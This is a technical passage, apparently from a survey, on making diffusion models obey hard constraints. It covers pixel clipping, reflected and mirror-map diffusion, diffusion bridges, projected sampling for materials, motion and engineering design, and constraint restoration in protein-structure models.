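Whether training on valid examples alone is enough depends largely on how the tolerance compares with the model's typical error. Suppose the errors in shadow length are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of one pixel. If the user accepts errors of up to three pixels, 99.7% of images pass. If the limit is a tenth of a pixel, only 8% of images from the same model pass. With the looser limit, there is little reason to accept the extra computation or distortion of an enforcement method.

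Discarding finished samples that fail a quick check makes a model trained only on valid examples usable in more cases. At the rates in Han and colleagues' sun scene, it takes about 1.4 attempts to get a complete image with no coarse violation, but about 200 to get one whose ratio is within 1% of the correct value. Whether repeated sampling is practical also depends on the time available. Naderiparizi and colleagues calculate that a vehicle planner whose samples fail half the time would need about 30 samples in parallel to reduce the chance that none is valid to one in a billion. That is easy for someone preparing simulator scenes overnight, but it may be too much for a computer on board a moving car.

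## Pixel ranges and other bounded regions: noise that cannot leave the feasible set

A digital image typically stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this range was the first constraint that diffusion models had to meet. Every training image satisfies it, but samplers still produce values outside it. Clipping those values brings them back into range but tends to oversaturate the colours. In 2023, several groups instead changed the noise, the space in which it acts or the process that removes it, so that samples end up inside a bounded region by construction.

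### Clipping and oversaturated colours

Models usually rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1. Noisy images are expected to go beyond this range, but a perfect denoiser's clean estimate stays within it, because the estimate is an average of possible images whose pixel values all lie between −1 and 1. The same argument works for any convex set. It doesn't work for a nonconvex set such as the floor around a pillar, because the average of two points on the floor can lie inside the pillar.

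Real networks make errors, which can take the sampler to states that training hardly covered, as in the bouncing-ball scenes. Lou and Ermon (2023) explain in *Reflected Diffusion Models* that these errors then compound, taking the sampler even further from the training data.

Guidance makes the drift much worse. Classifier-free guidance, a common way to make an image match a text prompt, runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

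guided estimate = D(xₜ, prompt) + w·(D(xₜ, prompt) − D(xₜ))

Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.8 with the prompt and 0.5 without it. A guidance weight of w = 1 gives 1.1, and w = 7 gives 2.9. When Lou and Ermon sampled small ImageNet photographs with w = 1 and no clipping, about half the runs diverged and produced blank images. With guidance from a separate classifier, about 75% diverged.

The usual remedy is static thresholding, which clips every pixel of the clean estimate to the allowed range at each step. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's image generator Imagen, reports that clipping is essential at high guidance weights. But as the weight rises, the images become oversaturated and lose detail. This happens because clipping sets the pixels at 1.1 and 2.9 in the example above to 1, so the contrast between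 them disappears and the sampler moves both toward full brightness.

Imagen's alternative, dynamic thresholding, sets s to a high percentile of the absolute pixel values. If s is above 1, it clips the image to the range from −s to s and divides everything by s. With s = 2.9, the two bright pixels become 1 and 0.38, so they remain distinct, but a pixel at 0.5 drops to 0.17. The Imagen paper found that this made images more realistic and matched them better to the text. Lou and Ermon saw no improvement over static clipping in their tests.

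Latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code that a decoder turns into pixels, usually do not use thresholding. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that dynamic thresholding does not directly apply to these models because their codes have no natural range. Their images can still be oversaturated, so the paper proposes adaptive projected guidance, which splits the guidance update into components parallel and perpendicular to the conditional estimate and weakens the parallel one. This adds almost no computation. *BS-LDM* (2024), which removes bones from chest X-rays with a latent model, clips the codes to a range that widens during sampling, because neither static nor dynamic thresholding produced clear soft tissue.

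Clipping the finished image would guarantee that its pixels are in range, but keeping them in range without degrading the image is harder.

### Reflected noise

Lou and Ermon suspect that saturation comes from a mismatch between training and sampling. The network learns from noisy images that spread beyond the pixel range, but the sampler clips the network's estimates. They prove that as the steps get smaller, both kinds of thresholding turn into a reflected process, in which a value that hits the boundary bounces back. Samplers with clipping therefore approximate a process that the network was not trained on, so Lou and Ermon train it on the reflected process.

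They rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and fold the noise back at the edges. If a pixel at 0.9 receives noise of 0.25, it would reach 1.15, so it bounces to 0.85. In continuous time,

dxₜ = σₜ·dBₜ + dLₜ

Here B is ordinary random motion, and L acts only at the boundary, where it cancels any outward movement. With enough noise, the pixel values spread evenly over the range. Generation therefore starts from uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise.

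The training loss keeps its usual form:

E‖s(xₜ, t) − ∇log p(xₜ | x₀)‖²

Only the density of the noisy value changes. Several unfolded positions end up at the same place after folding, so their probabilities add up. If the accumulated noise has variance σ² and k runs over all whole numbers, the density for one pixel is

p(xₜ | x₀) = Σₖ [N(xₜ + 2k; x₀, σ²) + N(−xₜ + 2k; x₀, σ²)]

A few terms are enough when σ is small. When σ is large, an equivalent series of cosine waves converges faster. Lou and Ermon switch between the two series, so they never need more than about five terms. The noise acts on each pixel separately, so training takes about as long as for an ordinary diffusion model.

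Every sampling step ends with the fold, so no sample can leave the feasible set whatever the network outputs, even with poor training or large steps. The guarantee is weaker for the deterministic sampler, which has no fold and relies on the score at the boundary having no component perpendicular to it. A trained network meets that condition only approximately.

At a guidance weight of 15, Lou and Ermon's sample images keep natural colours where the clipped baseline oversaturates. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their model had the best Inception Score of its time, 10.46, but its FID of 2.72 was worse than the leading 1.97. Lou and Ermon attribute the worse FID to faint leftover noise. An ordinary sampler can remove this noise at the end with Tweedie's formula, but the formula does not give a clean estimate from the reflected score. *Statistical guarantees for denoising reflected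 diffusion models* (2024) and *Reflected diffusion models adapt to low-dimensional data* (2026) study theoretically how well such models learn.

### Polytopes and barriers

*Diffusion Models for Constrained Domains* (Fishman, Klarner and colleagues, 2023) covers more general regions, mainly polytopes, whose flat walls are given by linear inequalities aᵢ·x < bᵢ. Its reflected version follows each random step in a straight line to the first wall, reverses the part of the motion that points into the wall, and continues for the rest of the step's length.

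Their other version makes the noise weaker near the walls. It uses the log-barrier function

φ(x) = −Σᵢ log(bᵢ − aᵢ·x)

which grows without limit at every wall. The second derivatives of φ set the size of the noise. Between 0 and 1, this size is x(1 − x)/√(x² + (1 − x)²), which is about 0.35 in the middle and 0.01 at a distance of 0.01 from an edge. In continuous time, the process never reaches the wall. A computer takes finite steps, however, and a large random draw can still overshoot. Fishman and colleagues' algorithm then projects the point back into the region, so in practice the guarantee comes from the projection.

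For a general polytope there is no convenient formula for p(xₜ | x₀). Training therefore has to simulate the noising path, and it uses a loss that does not contain this density:

E[½‖s(xₜ, t)‖² + div s(xₜ, t)]

The divergence, div s, is the sum of the derivatives of each component of s with respect to its own coordinate. Minimising this loss recovers the right score if s is zero on the boundary, so Fishman and colleagues multiply the network's output by a factor that reaches zero just before the boundary. This distorts the process slightly near the boundary, because only the perpendicular component of the true reflected score has to vanish there, but the factor also removes the parallel component.

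In tests on cubes and simplices (sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one), every sample from the reflected and barrier models was feasible, against 92.6% to 98.8% for ordinary diffusion. But in ten dimensions they fit the data much worse. On the cube, the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions, was 0.313 for the reflected model, 0.330 for the barrier model and 0.081 for ordinary diffusion. Fishman and colleagues note that their ten-dimensional data mostly lie away from the boundaries, and that they chose settings that suit ordinary models. For data like these, it would probably be better to generate about 4% more samples with the ordinary model and discard the invalid ones.

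### A mirror map worked by hand

*Mirror Diffusion Models for Constrained and Watermarked Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) transforms the variables and leaves the noise unchanged. It uses a strictly convex function φ, defined on the feasible set, whose gradient grows without limit at the boundary. The mirror map y = ∇φ(x) maps the set onto the whole space, and its inverse maps every point back into the feasible set.

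For a number between 0 and 1, the function φ(x) = x·log x + (1 − x)·log(1 − x) gives

y = log(x/(1 − x)) and x = 1/(1 + e^(−y))

The second formula is the logistic function. A data point at x = 0.9 becomes y = 2.197. When aₜ = 0.8, the noise has standard deviation 0.6, so a draw of ε = 1 gives yₜ = 0.8·2.197 + 0.6 = 2.358, which corresponds to x = 0.914. Even an extreme draw of ε = 5 gives yₜ = 4.758, or x = 0.991. The network learns to predict the noise with the ordinary loss, E‖ε − ε̂(yₜ, t)‖². To generate a sample, one runs an ordinary sampler on y and applies the logistic function at the end.

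No sample can leave the range [0, 1], because the logistic function only outputs values between 0 and 1. The only numerical flaw is that in single precision the function returns exactly 1 once y exceeds about 17.

Near the boundary, the map changes which errors matter. The table shows what happens to x if the generated y is off by 0.5.

| True x | True y | x if y is 0.5 too low | x if y is 0.5 too high |
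|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.845 | 0.937 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.9836 | 0.9939 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.9984 | 0.9994 |

The loss penalizes an error in y equally wherever it occurs, although such errors do little harm near the edge of the range and a lot in the middle. The gap between 0.99 and 0.999 is slightly larger in y than the gap between 0.5 and 0.9, so the network may use much of its capacity on differences that nobody can see.

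Data exactly on the boundary are also a problem because y is infinite there, so we first have to move white pixels slightly inward. If we map pixel value v to (v + ½)/256, white becomes y = 6.24, and a white background produces a sharp spike at that value in the distribution of y. An error of 0.5 around the spike still rounds to white, but the same error in a mid-grey area shifts the pixel by about 31 levels.

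Liu, Chen and colleagues tested mirror maps on balls and simplices. In the simplex tests, ordinary diffusion placed 0.73% of samples outside the simplex in one three-dimensional case and 68.83% in twenty dimensions. The mirror model had no violations, and its fit was mostly similar or better. It took 8% more time than ordinary diffusion, while Fishman and colleagues' reflected method took more than 12 times as long.

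True mirror maps exist only for convex sets, and a useful one also needs an easily computed inverse. For polytopes, the log-barrier map is numerically unstable at the boundary and generally has no closed-form inverse, so Liu, Chen and colleagues replace it with a rescaled hyperbolic tangent. *Neural Approximate Mirror Maps for Constrained Diffusion Models* (2024) trains networks to act as approximate maps for non-convex sets, but the guarantee is then only approximate. Torsion angles and residue frames for molecules, and symmetry-based descriptions of crystals, also enforce hard constraints through the choice of representation.

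Reflection, barriers and mirror maps all build the feasible set into training, so if its boundary changes, the network has to learn a new score.

### Bridges that end in the feasible set

The set of allowed positions for 25 vehicles on a road map has no simple formula for reflections and no mirror map. Diffusion bridges need neither, because they let intermediate states leave C and steer the path so that it ends inside.

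*Let us Build Bridges* (2022) starts with pure random motion, with no learned part, and conditions it on ending in C. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diffusion Bridges on Constrained Domains*, develop the approach for products of intervals and discrete sets. The required push is the gradient of the log probability of ending in C, the same kind of term that is so hard to compute for a trained model. For Gaussian motion and an interval from a to b, it is easy. If τ is the standard deviation of the noise still to come,

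push = ∇log[Φ((b − xₜ)/τ) − Φ((a − xₜ)/τ)]

The push alone generates points spread uniformly over the interval. A network adds drift to match the data and is trained with the ordinary denoising loss applied to the sum of network and push. As τ goes to zero, the push outside the interval grows without limit and overwhelms any bounded drift from the network, so the path must end inside. This result holds in continuous time, and a sampler with finite steps only approximates it.

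Naderiparizi, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Generative Modeling with Manually Bridged Diffusion Models*, replace the exact push with one designed by hand. Like the fine-tuning method IMCD, this requires a violation measure ℓ(x) with a usable gradient, such as the overlap area of two cars. The score becomes

s(xₜ, t) − γ(t)·∇ℓ(xₜ)

where γ starts near zero and goes to infinity as the noise disappears. In effect, this is a soft penalty that hardens during sampling. In their traffic test, the weight on collisions reaches 2.5 million at the lowest noise level. To impose several rules, one adds their pushes.

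The guarantee is weaker than the one for an exact bridge. Naderiparizi and colleagues prove that the penalised densities end up entirely inside C, but they do not prove that a sampler following the scores of those densities also ends up there. *BridgeGuard* (2026), which builds on manual bridges for autonomous driving, repeats this caveat.

The enormous push also makes training unstable, so Naderiparizi and colleagues give the network the gradient of ℓ as an extra input, much as IMCD does. Together, the push and the extra input cut the share of traffic scenes with a collision or an off-road vehicle from 23.00% to 0.10%, with almost no loss of fit to held-out scenes. The extra input without the push did not help (24.52%). Adding the push to an already trained model removed every violation but made the fit much worse. Unlike a reflected model for one fixed region, a single bridged model can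 handle many road maps, because ℓ can be recomputed for each.

A watermarking test compares several of these approaches on pictures of animals. An image counts as watermarked if its components along 100 secret directions all lie between −0.9 and 0.9. Every training image satisfies this rule, and FID measures the distance between the generated images and the training images.

| Method | Images that break the rule | FID |
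|---|---|---|
| Training on valid images only | 91.52% | 2.95 |
| The same model, projected once at the end | 0% | 2.90 |
| Mirror map | 0% | 3.73 |
| Manual bridge | 0.02% | 2.65 |

A single projection at the end gives a better FID here than the mirror map, but more than 91% of the images need correcting, and the projection moves all of those onto the boundary. FID responds mainly to visible features, so it probably misses most of this concentration along the secret directions. The manual bridge has the best FID, but Naderiparizi and colleagues say it takes a lot of tuning. Bad choices of the noise schedule, the lowest noise level or the strength of the push can yield samples that satisfy the constraint but are otherwise unusable.

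### Landing on curved and non-convex sets

Equality constraints and non-convex inequalities are harder to enforce, since the feasible set may be a thin curved surface with edges. Methods that project after every step usually run a Newton solver, which adjusts the point repeatedly until it is close enough to the surface. Jeon and colleagues instead use landing, an optimisation technique that makes one small correction per step and leaves the rest to later steps.

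The noise and the learned score move the sample only along the surface. A separate drift reduces the violation:

−α·σₜ²·∇Jᵀ·G⁻¹·J, with G = ∇J·∇Jᵀ

J lists the equality constraints and any inequalities at or beyond their limits, ∇J contains their gradients, and α sets the speed. In continuous time, violations of the equality constraints decay exponentially, and a sample that starts on the surface stays there.

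For example, if the constraint is x₁² + x₂² = 1, a point at distance 1.1 from the centre violates it by 0.21. If the product of α·σₜ² and the step size is 1, one correction moves the point to a distance of 1.0045 and reduces the violation to 0.009. The correction evaluates the constraint formula and its gradient once, with no inner loop.

For inequalities, the drift steers samples slightly inside the boundary. Samples stick to the edge if this margin is too small and crowd into the interior if it is too large. Jeon and colleagues also give the sample momentum, so that noise changes its velocity instead of its position, which makes paths smoother and reduces the number of steps needed. The training loss compares the network's predicted reverse step with the recorded noising path and counts only the error along the surface, because intermediate states may lie slightly off the surface.

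The reported sampling speedup of up to 47 times comes from tests on three-dimensional surfaces that a neural network describes. Part of the gain comes from shorter paths, since landing with momentum used 30 steps and an earlier method with projections used 400. Training took 360 seconds instead of 1,916. A test on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used as a benchmark, isolates the effect of landing better because both versions have momentum. Landing took 0.13 milliseconds per sample with no failures, while projecting at every step took 1.13 milliseconds and failed in 20% of runs.

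| Task | Average equality error | Average inequality error |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces described by a network | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | none imposed |
| Alanine dipeptide, final projection | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Alanine dipeptide, no final projection | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Robot arm, no final projection | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

These errors are tiny but not zero. Landing lets the noise carry each step slightly outside the feasible set, then pulls the sample back. This is adequate when a tolerance of one part in ten thousand is acceptable, and a final projection can reduce the errors further if the solver succeeds.

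Landing also still requires training for a particular feasible set. Training stores whole noising paths, so memory use grows with their length. If the set has separate pieces, the starting noise must cover them in the right proportions, because a path that follows the surface cannot cross the gaps. Landing offers less benefit on simple shapes. For wildfire locations on a sphere, where exact projection is easy, the older projection method matched the data better than landing with momentum, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.051 against 0.069.

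## Material microstructures and engineered parts: projecting the sample at every step

Reflected noise, mirror maps and landing tie a network to one feasible set. This is awkward for a materials engineer who wants 30% voids in one porous solid and 50% in the next, and has few images of either. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024) enforces the constraint during sampling, without changing training. Its projected diffusion model (PDM) replaces the sample with the nearest feasible point after every small step, so one network can serve any constraint for which that point can be computed.

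### Sampling as constrained optimisation

PDM uses a sampler called annealed Langevin dynamics, which takes many small steps at each noise level before moving to the next one:

x ← x + γ·s(x, t) + √(2γ)·ε

Here s is the score, γ the step size and ε fresh Gaussian noise. Without the last term this would be gradient ascent, the standard optimisation method for climbing towards higher values, in this case of the log-probability. Christopher and colleagues therefore treat sampling as an optimisation problem: minimise −log p(xₜ), summed over the noise levels, with every xₜ in C. Optimisers usually handle such a requirement by projecting after each step. With P_C(x) standing for the projection of x onto C, the complete algorithm goes as follows:

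1. Draw x from Gaussian noise at the highest noise level.
2. Choose the step size γ for the current noise level. It gets smaller as the noise falls.
3. Draw fresh noise ε and compute the score s(x, t) with the network.
4. Move to x + γ·s(x, t) + √(2γ)·ε.
5. Replace the result with P_C of it.
6. Repeat lines 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, then go to the next noise level and return to line 2.
7. After the last level, return x.

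The experiments used 10 noise levels with 100 steps at each, so each sample took 1,000 passes through the network and up to 1,000 projections.

The comparison with optimisation motivates line 5, but it shouldn't be taken too literally. An optimiser would climb to a peak and return much the same design every time. Christopher and colleagues argue that the noise becomes negligible towards the end, but for a given gradient the noise term shrinks more slowly than the gradient term. At γ = 0.0001, the gradient is multiplied by 0.0001 and the noise by 0.014. PDM is closer to a random walk that the projection keeps pulling back into C, and this randomness helps it produce varied samples.

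### Porosity on six pixels

In a greyscale image of a material with pixel values from −1 to 1, Christopher and colleagues count every pixel below zero as damaged, or porous. The constraint fixes the number of such pixels. The projection sorts the pixels by value and moves those closest to zero across the threshold until the count is right, leaving all others unchanged.

Take an image of six pixels, two of which are pores. The table shows its projections for three different targets.

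| | Top row | Bottom row | Squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (2 pores) | 0.80, −0.60, 0.10 | −0.90, 0.30, 0.05 | |
| Target of 3 pores | 0.80, −0.60, 0.10 | −0.90, 0.30, −0.001 | 0.0026 |
| Target of 4 pores | 0.80, −0.60, −0.001 | −0.90, 0.30, −0.001 | 0.0128 |
| Target of 1 pore | 0.80, 0, 0.10 | −0.90, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.36 |

The value −0.001 is an arbitrary small margin. Pore values must be strictly below zero, so a slightly closer value always exists and there is no nearest point.

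The projection changes pixels regardless of where they lie or whether the new pores look realistic. If a finished image of 256 by 256 pixels has 20% pores and the target is 50%, one projection moves about 19,700 pixels to the same shade just below the threshold. When the projection happens in the middle of sampling, the network still has many steps left to turn those pixels into plausible pores.

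### Microstructures with porosities absent from training

For the materials experiment, Christopher and colleagues took all their training data from a single microscope image of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels. They cut it into patches of 64 by 64 pixels, enlarged these to 256 by 256, and tested the models on porosity levels far from those in the patches. A diffusion model conditioned on the desired porosity often failed to produce it, even with some error allowed. PDM produced the exact porosity in every sample, and its image quality was about equal to the conditional model's. The crystals and voids in its samples also matched the statistics of the real material better.

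A single projection at the end also satisfied the constraint, but it visibly damaged the images and worsened their FID so much that Christopher and colleagues consider them unsuitable for this application. In the watermarking test on animal pictures, one final projection left FID almost unchanged. The watermark needed only slight, invisible changes, whereas an unusual porosity requires changes to a large part of the picture. The distance between the unconstrained samples and the feasible set is probably a good guide to whether one projection is enough.

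PDM's good results here also depend on how the network was trained. Christopher and colleagues trained theirs to match the score. They report that a model trained with the other common diffusion loss failed to produce viable images when they projected its samples, with an FID of 388 on the microstructures. Projection therefore may not work with every pretrained model.

### Obstacles, gravity and walking figures

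The obstacle test has a non-convex feasible set. The model generates a path as a chain of points, and every segment between neighbouring points must avoid the obstacles, some of which were absent during training. For a round obstacle, the closest point of each segment must be at least one radius from the centre. Other shapes are built from circles. An interior-point solver computes the projection.

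PDM found a collision-free path in 100% of single attempts on both test maps. The learned baseline, Motion Planning Diffusion, succeeded in 77.1% on one map and 53.3% on the other. Path lengths were similar. Passing the baseline's paths to an optimisation solver afterwards did not change its success rates, so the solver apparently could not repair a path that started on the wrong side of an obstacle.

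These rates are for one attempt each, and PDM's attempts are very slow. The table gives the average time per sample.

| Task | Conditional model (seconds) | PDM (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Microstructures | 18.51 | 26.89 |
| Falling object | 35.30 | 48.85 |
| Paths around obstacles | 0.56 | 383.40 |
| Human motion | 13.79 | 682.40 |

Projecting adds almost no time when it only involves sorting pixels. On the microstructures, the same model with a single projection at the end still took 26.01 seconds. With an interior-point solver on two processor cores, the projections take up most of the running time. Christopher and colleagues did not optimise their code, and they suggest starting to project later in the run or starting each solve from the previous solution. Still, the baseline could draw more than 600 paths in the time PDM took for one. If every attempt had an independent 53.3% chance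 of success, ten attempts would all fail on only about one problem in 2,000. But the baseline's success rate had a standard deviation of 35.7 points, so its chance of success may be much lower on some problems, and those are the ones that would justify PDM's extra computation.

In the gravity test, the model generates six video frames of a falling object. Christopher and colleagues trained it only on motion under the Earth's gravity, then imposed the Moon's. PDM put the object in exactly the right place in every frame, with good image quality. A conditional video model produced no exactly correct samples even under the Earth's gravity, and its errors were larger under the Moon's.

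The projection finds the object, erases it, calculates its correct position from the equation of motion and pastes it there. The lunar gravity therefore comes from the equation rather than the diffusion model, which only generates a convincing picture around the object. This is also a looser projection than the one in the algorithm, because the edited frame is not necessarily the nearest feasible one in pixel values.

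For human motion, figures were not allowed to sink into the floor or float above it. PDM had no violations, while the best versions of PhysDiff, an earlier method that corrects motions with a physics simulator, still produced some sinking and some floating. PhysDiff's motions were closer to real ones, though, with an FID of 0.43 to 0.51 against PDM's 0.71. PDM's projection puts the figure's lowest point at floor height. If it does so in every frame, it also prevents jumping.

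### What the proof covers

Christopher and colleagues claim to guarantee feasibility for convex sets, but for other sets they claim only experimental success. The porosity set is not convex. For example, if exactly one of two pixels must be a pore, the images (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both qualify, but their midpoint (0, 0) has no pore.

The porosity guarantee still holds because the algorithm ends with a projection, which sorts the pixels and always produces an image with the right count. The same reasoning applies to any feasible set, convex or not, as long as the solver returns a feasible point. A solver may fail to do so for non-convex obstacles, so the 100% success rate is an empirical result on two maps. A single projection at the end would give the same formal guarantee, but projecting at every step can improve the samples and, for difficult sets, provide a better starting point for the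 final solve.

According to the main theorem, a step from the projected point ends, on average, no farther from C than a step from the unprojected point. The theorem assumes that C is convex and that the sampler has already taken enough steps at the current noise level. It also assumes that the gradient of the log-density "is convex", which is an odd condition for a gradient. The proof uses a single global optimum, as though the density had one peak, but a density over paths that can pass an obstacle on either side has at least two. The proof then accounts for the noise by using the fact that its mean is zero, which is not enough in general because the distance to a set is not a linear function.

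A companion result is easier to trust. A step that starts inside C can end no farther outside it than the length of the step, so the projections have less to correct as the steps shrink. The result assumes that the score doesn't grow too fast, but not that C is convex. None of these results establish that feasible samples appear with the right frequencies, and tests on fluid flow show that projection can get those frequencies wrong.

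### Constraints on a decoded image

PDM works on pixels directly, which limits the size and quality of its images. Latent models such as Stable Diffusion draw better large images, but nobody knows how to write "30% pores" as a rule about their compressed codes. Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, get around this by defining the constraint on the decoded image. After each sampling step has produced a code z′, they look for a nearby code z that minimises

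g(dec(z)) + ‖dec(z) − dec(z′)‖² / (2λ)

where dec is the decoder, g measures the violation, and λ sets how much the image may change. The decoder is differentiable, so the chain rule turns a gradient with respect to pixels into one with respect to the code:

∇g(dec(z)) = Jᵀ·∇ₓg

with J the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. The sampler decodes the image, measures the violation, nudges the code along this gradient and repeats until the violation falls below a tolerance. Neither the denoiser nor the decoder needs retraining. Two more obvious methods failed: projecting the decoded image and encoding it again, and training a network to correct the codes. Both produced images that looked little like the training data.

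In an early version of the paper, Zampini and colleagues warned that this correction is not in general a projection of the latent code, because the nearest feasible image need not come from the nearest feasible code. In the published version, they accept the term if the latent space is smooth enough. The exact guarantee comes from one more projection, applied to the pixels after the final decoding, so it holds whether or not the earlier correction is a true projection. Both versions describe the porosity problem as convex, which the two-pixel example contradicts, but sorting still gives the right count.

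The published version adds a theorem on how closely the samples follow the training distribution, and concludes that the drift is negligible in practice. That conclusion can't hold for a porosity that almost never occurs in the training data. If a share ρ of the training distribution lies in the feasible set C, any distribution confined to C has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least log(1/ρ) from the training distribution, which is 13.8 when ρ is one in a million.

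The microstructure results are nevertheless good. The images came from the same source as before, now enlarged to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Method | Porosity off by more than 10% | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Latent model with the porosity in the prompt | 68.4% | 10.8 |
| PDM on pixels | 0% | 30.7 |
| Latent model with corrections | 0% | 13.5 |

Most of the gap between the last two rows probably comes from the better image model, since the uncorrected latent model also scores far better than PDM. The first row's small lead in FID may be partly due to its missed porosity targets, because images that miss an unusual target stay closer to the training images. The corrected model was clearly better at reproducing the distribution of void diameters, a property that matters to materials scientists, with an error of 0.47 against 1.58 at 30% porosity and 0.12 against 0.31 at 50%. Corrections raised the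 time per image from 10 to 50 seconds.

Zampini and colleagues also designed metamaterials, which get their mechanical behaviour from a repeating pattern of cells. The target was a stress–strain curve, which describes how strongly the material resists as it is compressed. Only a simulator, the commercial program Abaqus, can compute this curve for a given shape, and it provides no gradient. The method therefore makes ten slightly altered copies of the shape, simulates each one and uses the results to decide how to change the design. In one example, four rounds reduced the mean squared error from 179.5 to 1.2.

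Across the tests, the average error was 1.4, compared with 6.4 for an earlier specialised diffusion model and 7.1 for the uncorrected latent model. The share of physically invalid shapes was 5%, compared with 20% and 55%. Part of this lead comes from access to the simulator, which was used both to correct the designs and to score them. For a target curve outside the stress range of the training data, the error was 78.3, lower than the other models' 99.6 and 127.3 but still far from a match. Each round takes about 30 seconds, so a design that needs five takes two and a half minutes. The method searches until it reaches a tolerance, and it offers no guarantee like the one for porosity. The same is true of the paper's test on copyrighted characters, which uses a classifier instead of the simulator.

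### Engineering benchmarks

*EngiBench* (Felten, Apaza and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test bed for such design problems. Each problem combines a dataset of designs with a physics simulator, and the problems cover aerofoils, beams, heat conductors, optical devices and power electronics. One measure, the ratio of violated constraints, is the share of generated designs that violate at least one constraint. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (Zhao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conditional diffusion model violated constraints in nearly 100% of its designs on two of the problems, a beam and a two-dimensional heat conductor.

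That figure may overstate the problem, because the benchmark allows no tolerance for equalities, so almost any continuous output counts as a violation. The ratio doesn't distinguish a beam with 0.1% too much material from one that would collapse. A beam in this benchmark is a grid of 50 by 100 material densities between 0 and 1, with a requested overall amount of material. If the violations come from getting this amount wrong, the designs are easy to project exactly by shifting all the densities by the same number, clipping them to the allowed range, and adjusting the shift until the total is right.

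Engineers also often use a generated design only as a starting point for a conventional optimiser. Felten and colleagues therefore measure the cumulative optimality gap, which adds up how far the design lags behind the best known one over the whole optimisation run. They note that engineers sometimes prefer a blurry design that is easy to optimise over a sharp one that is not. A small violation in the starting design matters little if the optimiser enforces the constraint later.

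### Building a design piece by piece

Zhao and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from failures like these that generating all parts of a design at once is a structural weakness. They propose placing the parts one after another. Their main test is the tangram, a puzzle in which seven flat pieces must form a shape described in words, such as a perched bird. The pieces must all connect without overlapping.

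Their theoretical argument rests on a short inequality. Let μ be the share of all possible layouts that satisfy the rules within a tolerance, and let K be the highest density the model assigns to any such layout, relative to a uniform distribution. Then

P(valid) ≤ K·μ

A tangram layout has seven pieces and 21 coordinates, two for each piece's position and one for its angle. Connecting the pieces takes at least six contacts, each of which fixes at least one number, so μ is at most about ε⁶ for a tolerance ε, up to an unknown constant. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 10⁻¹². Guidance cannot change μ, so it would have to raise K to around 10¹².

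The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show that diffusion must fail. Fixing six numbers to within 1% of their range multiplies the density by 10¹², and image models fix far more numbers. The bound also doesn't rule out projection, which puts samples exactly on the thin feasible set, where K is infinite. Zhao and colleagues tested diffusion with guidance but did not run a projected sampler, so their experiments don't show how PDM would do on tangrams.

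In their sequential method, the model chooses each placement from a list. A new piece must touch one already placed at a matching corner or edge midpoint, in one of eight rotations, and a filter removes placements that overlap. This is a partial form of hard enforcement by representation, because the model cannot place one piece on top of another but can still reach a position where the remaining pieces no longer fit. To avoid such dead ends, they either train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good finished assemblies, or use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries possible continuations before each move.

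| Method | Valid tangrams | Rectangles, easy | Rectangles, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no guidance | 0.0% | 88.5% | 21.0% |
| Diffusion, strongest guidance | 4.3% | 97.0% | 15.5% |
| Piece by piece with filter | 86.4% | 51.5% | 1.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 99.3% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| With tree search | 99.3% | 96.0% | 51.0% |

The rectangle columns come from a simpler task, packing rectangles that fill less than 30% (easy) or at least 70% (hard) of a box. Building piece by piece with only the filter did much worse than diffusion because it did not look ahead, and placing each piece legally does not guarantee room for the last one. Strong guidance prevented more overlaps but lowered success on the hard problems, presumably by pushing rectangles out of the box.

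Tree search took 124 seconds per tangram, about half as long as the 1,000-step diffusion model, while the plain sequential model took just over one second. The method needs a short list of sensible next moves. Floor plans and assemblies of standard parts have one, and Zhao and colleagues name floor plans, computer-aided design and molecules as natural next applications. It is less clear what the pieces would be in a beam described by 5,000 continuous densities, or in a porous solid whose voids have no standard shape.

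## Protein and drug-molecule structures: dropping built-in chemistry and putting it back

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, and drug designers want to know where every atom of the pair sits. Structure predictors compute this from the protein's sequence of amino acids and the chemical formula of the ligand, the molecule that binds to it. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, described proteins in a way that made many chemical errors impossible. Its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, is a diffusion model that generates plain atom coordinates and relies on training data for nearly all of the chemistry. One family of models thus went from hard enforcement by representation to data-only exclusion, which amounts to a natural experiment. Since then, several groups have tried to restore the lost rules during sampling.

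### Frames, torsion angles and handedness

Placing four atoms bonded in a row takes twelve numbers. Six give the group's position and orientation. The other six describe its shape: three bond lengths, two angles between neighbouring bonds, and one torsion angle, which is the twist around the middle bond. Chemistry nearly fixes the bond lengths and bond angles, so only the torsion angle varies widely. A single bond between two carbon atoms, for example, is always close to 1.5 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre). The shape of a chain of n atoms takes 3n − 6 numbers, but only n − 3 are torsion angles. A model that generates just the torsion angles and looks up the rest in a table cannot produce a stretched bond.

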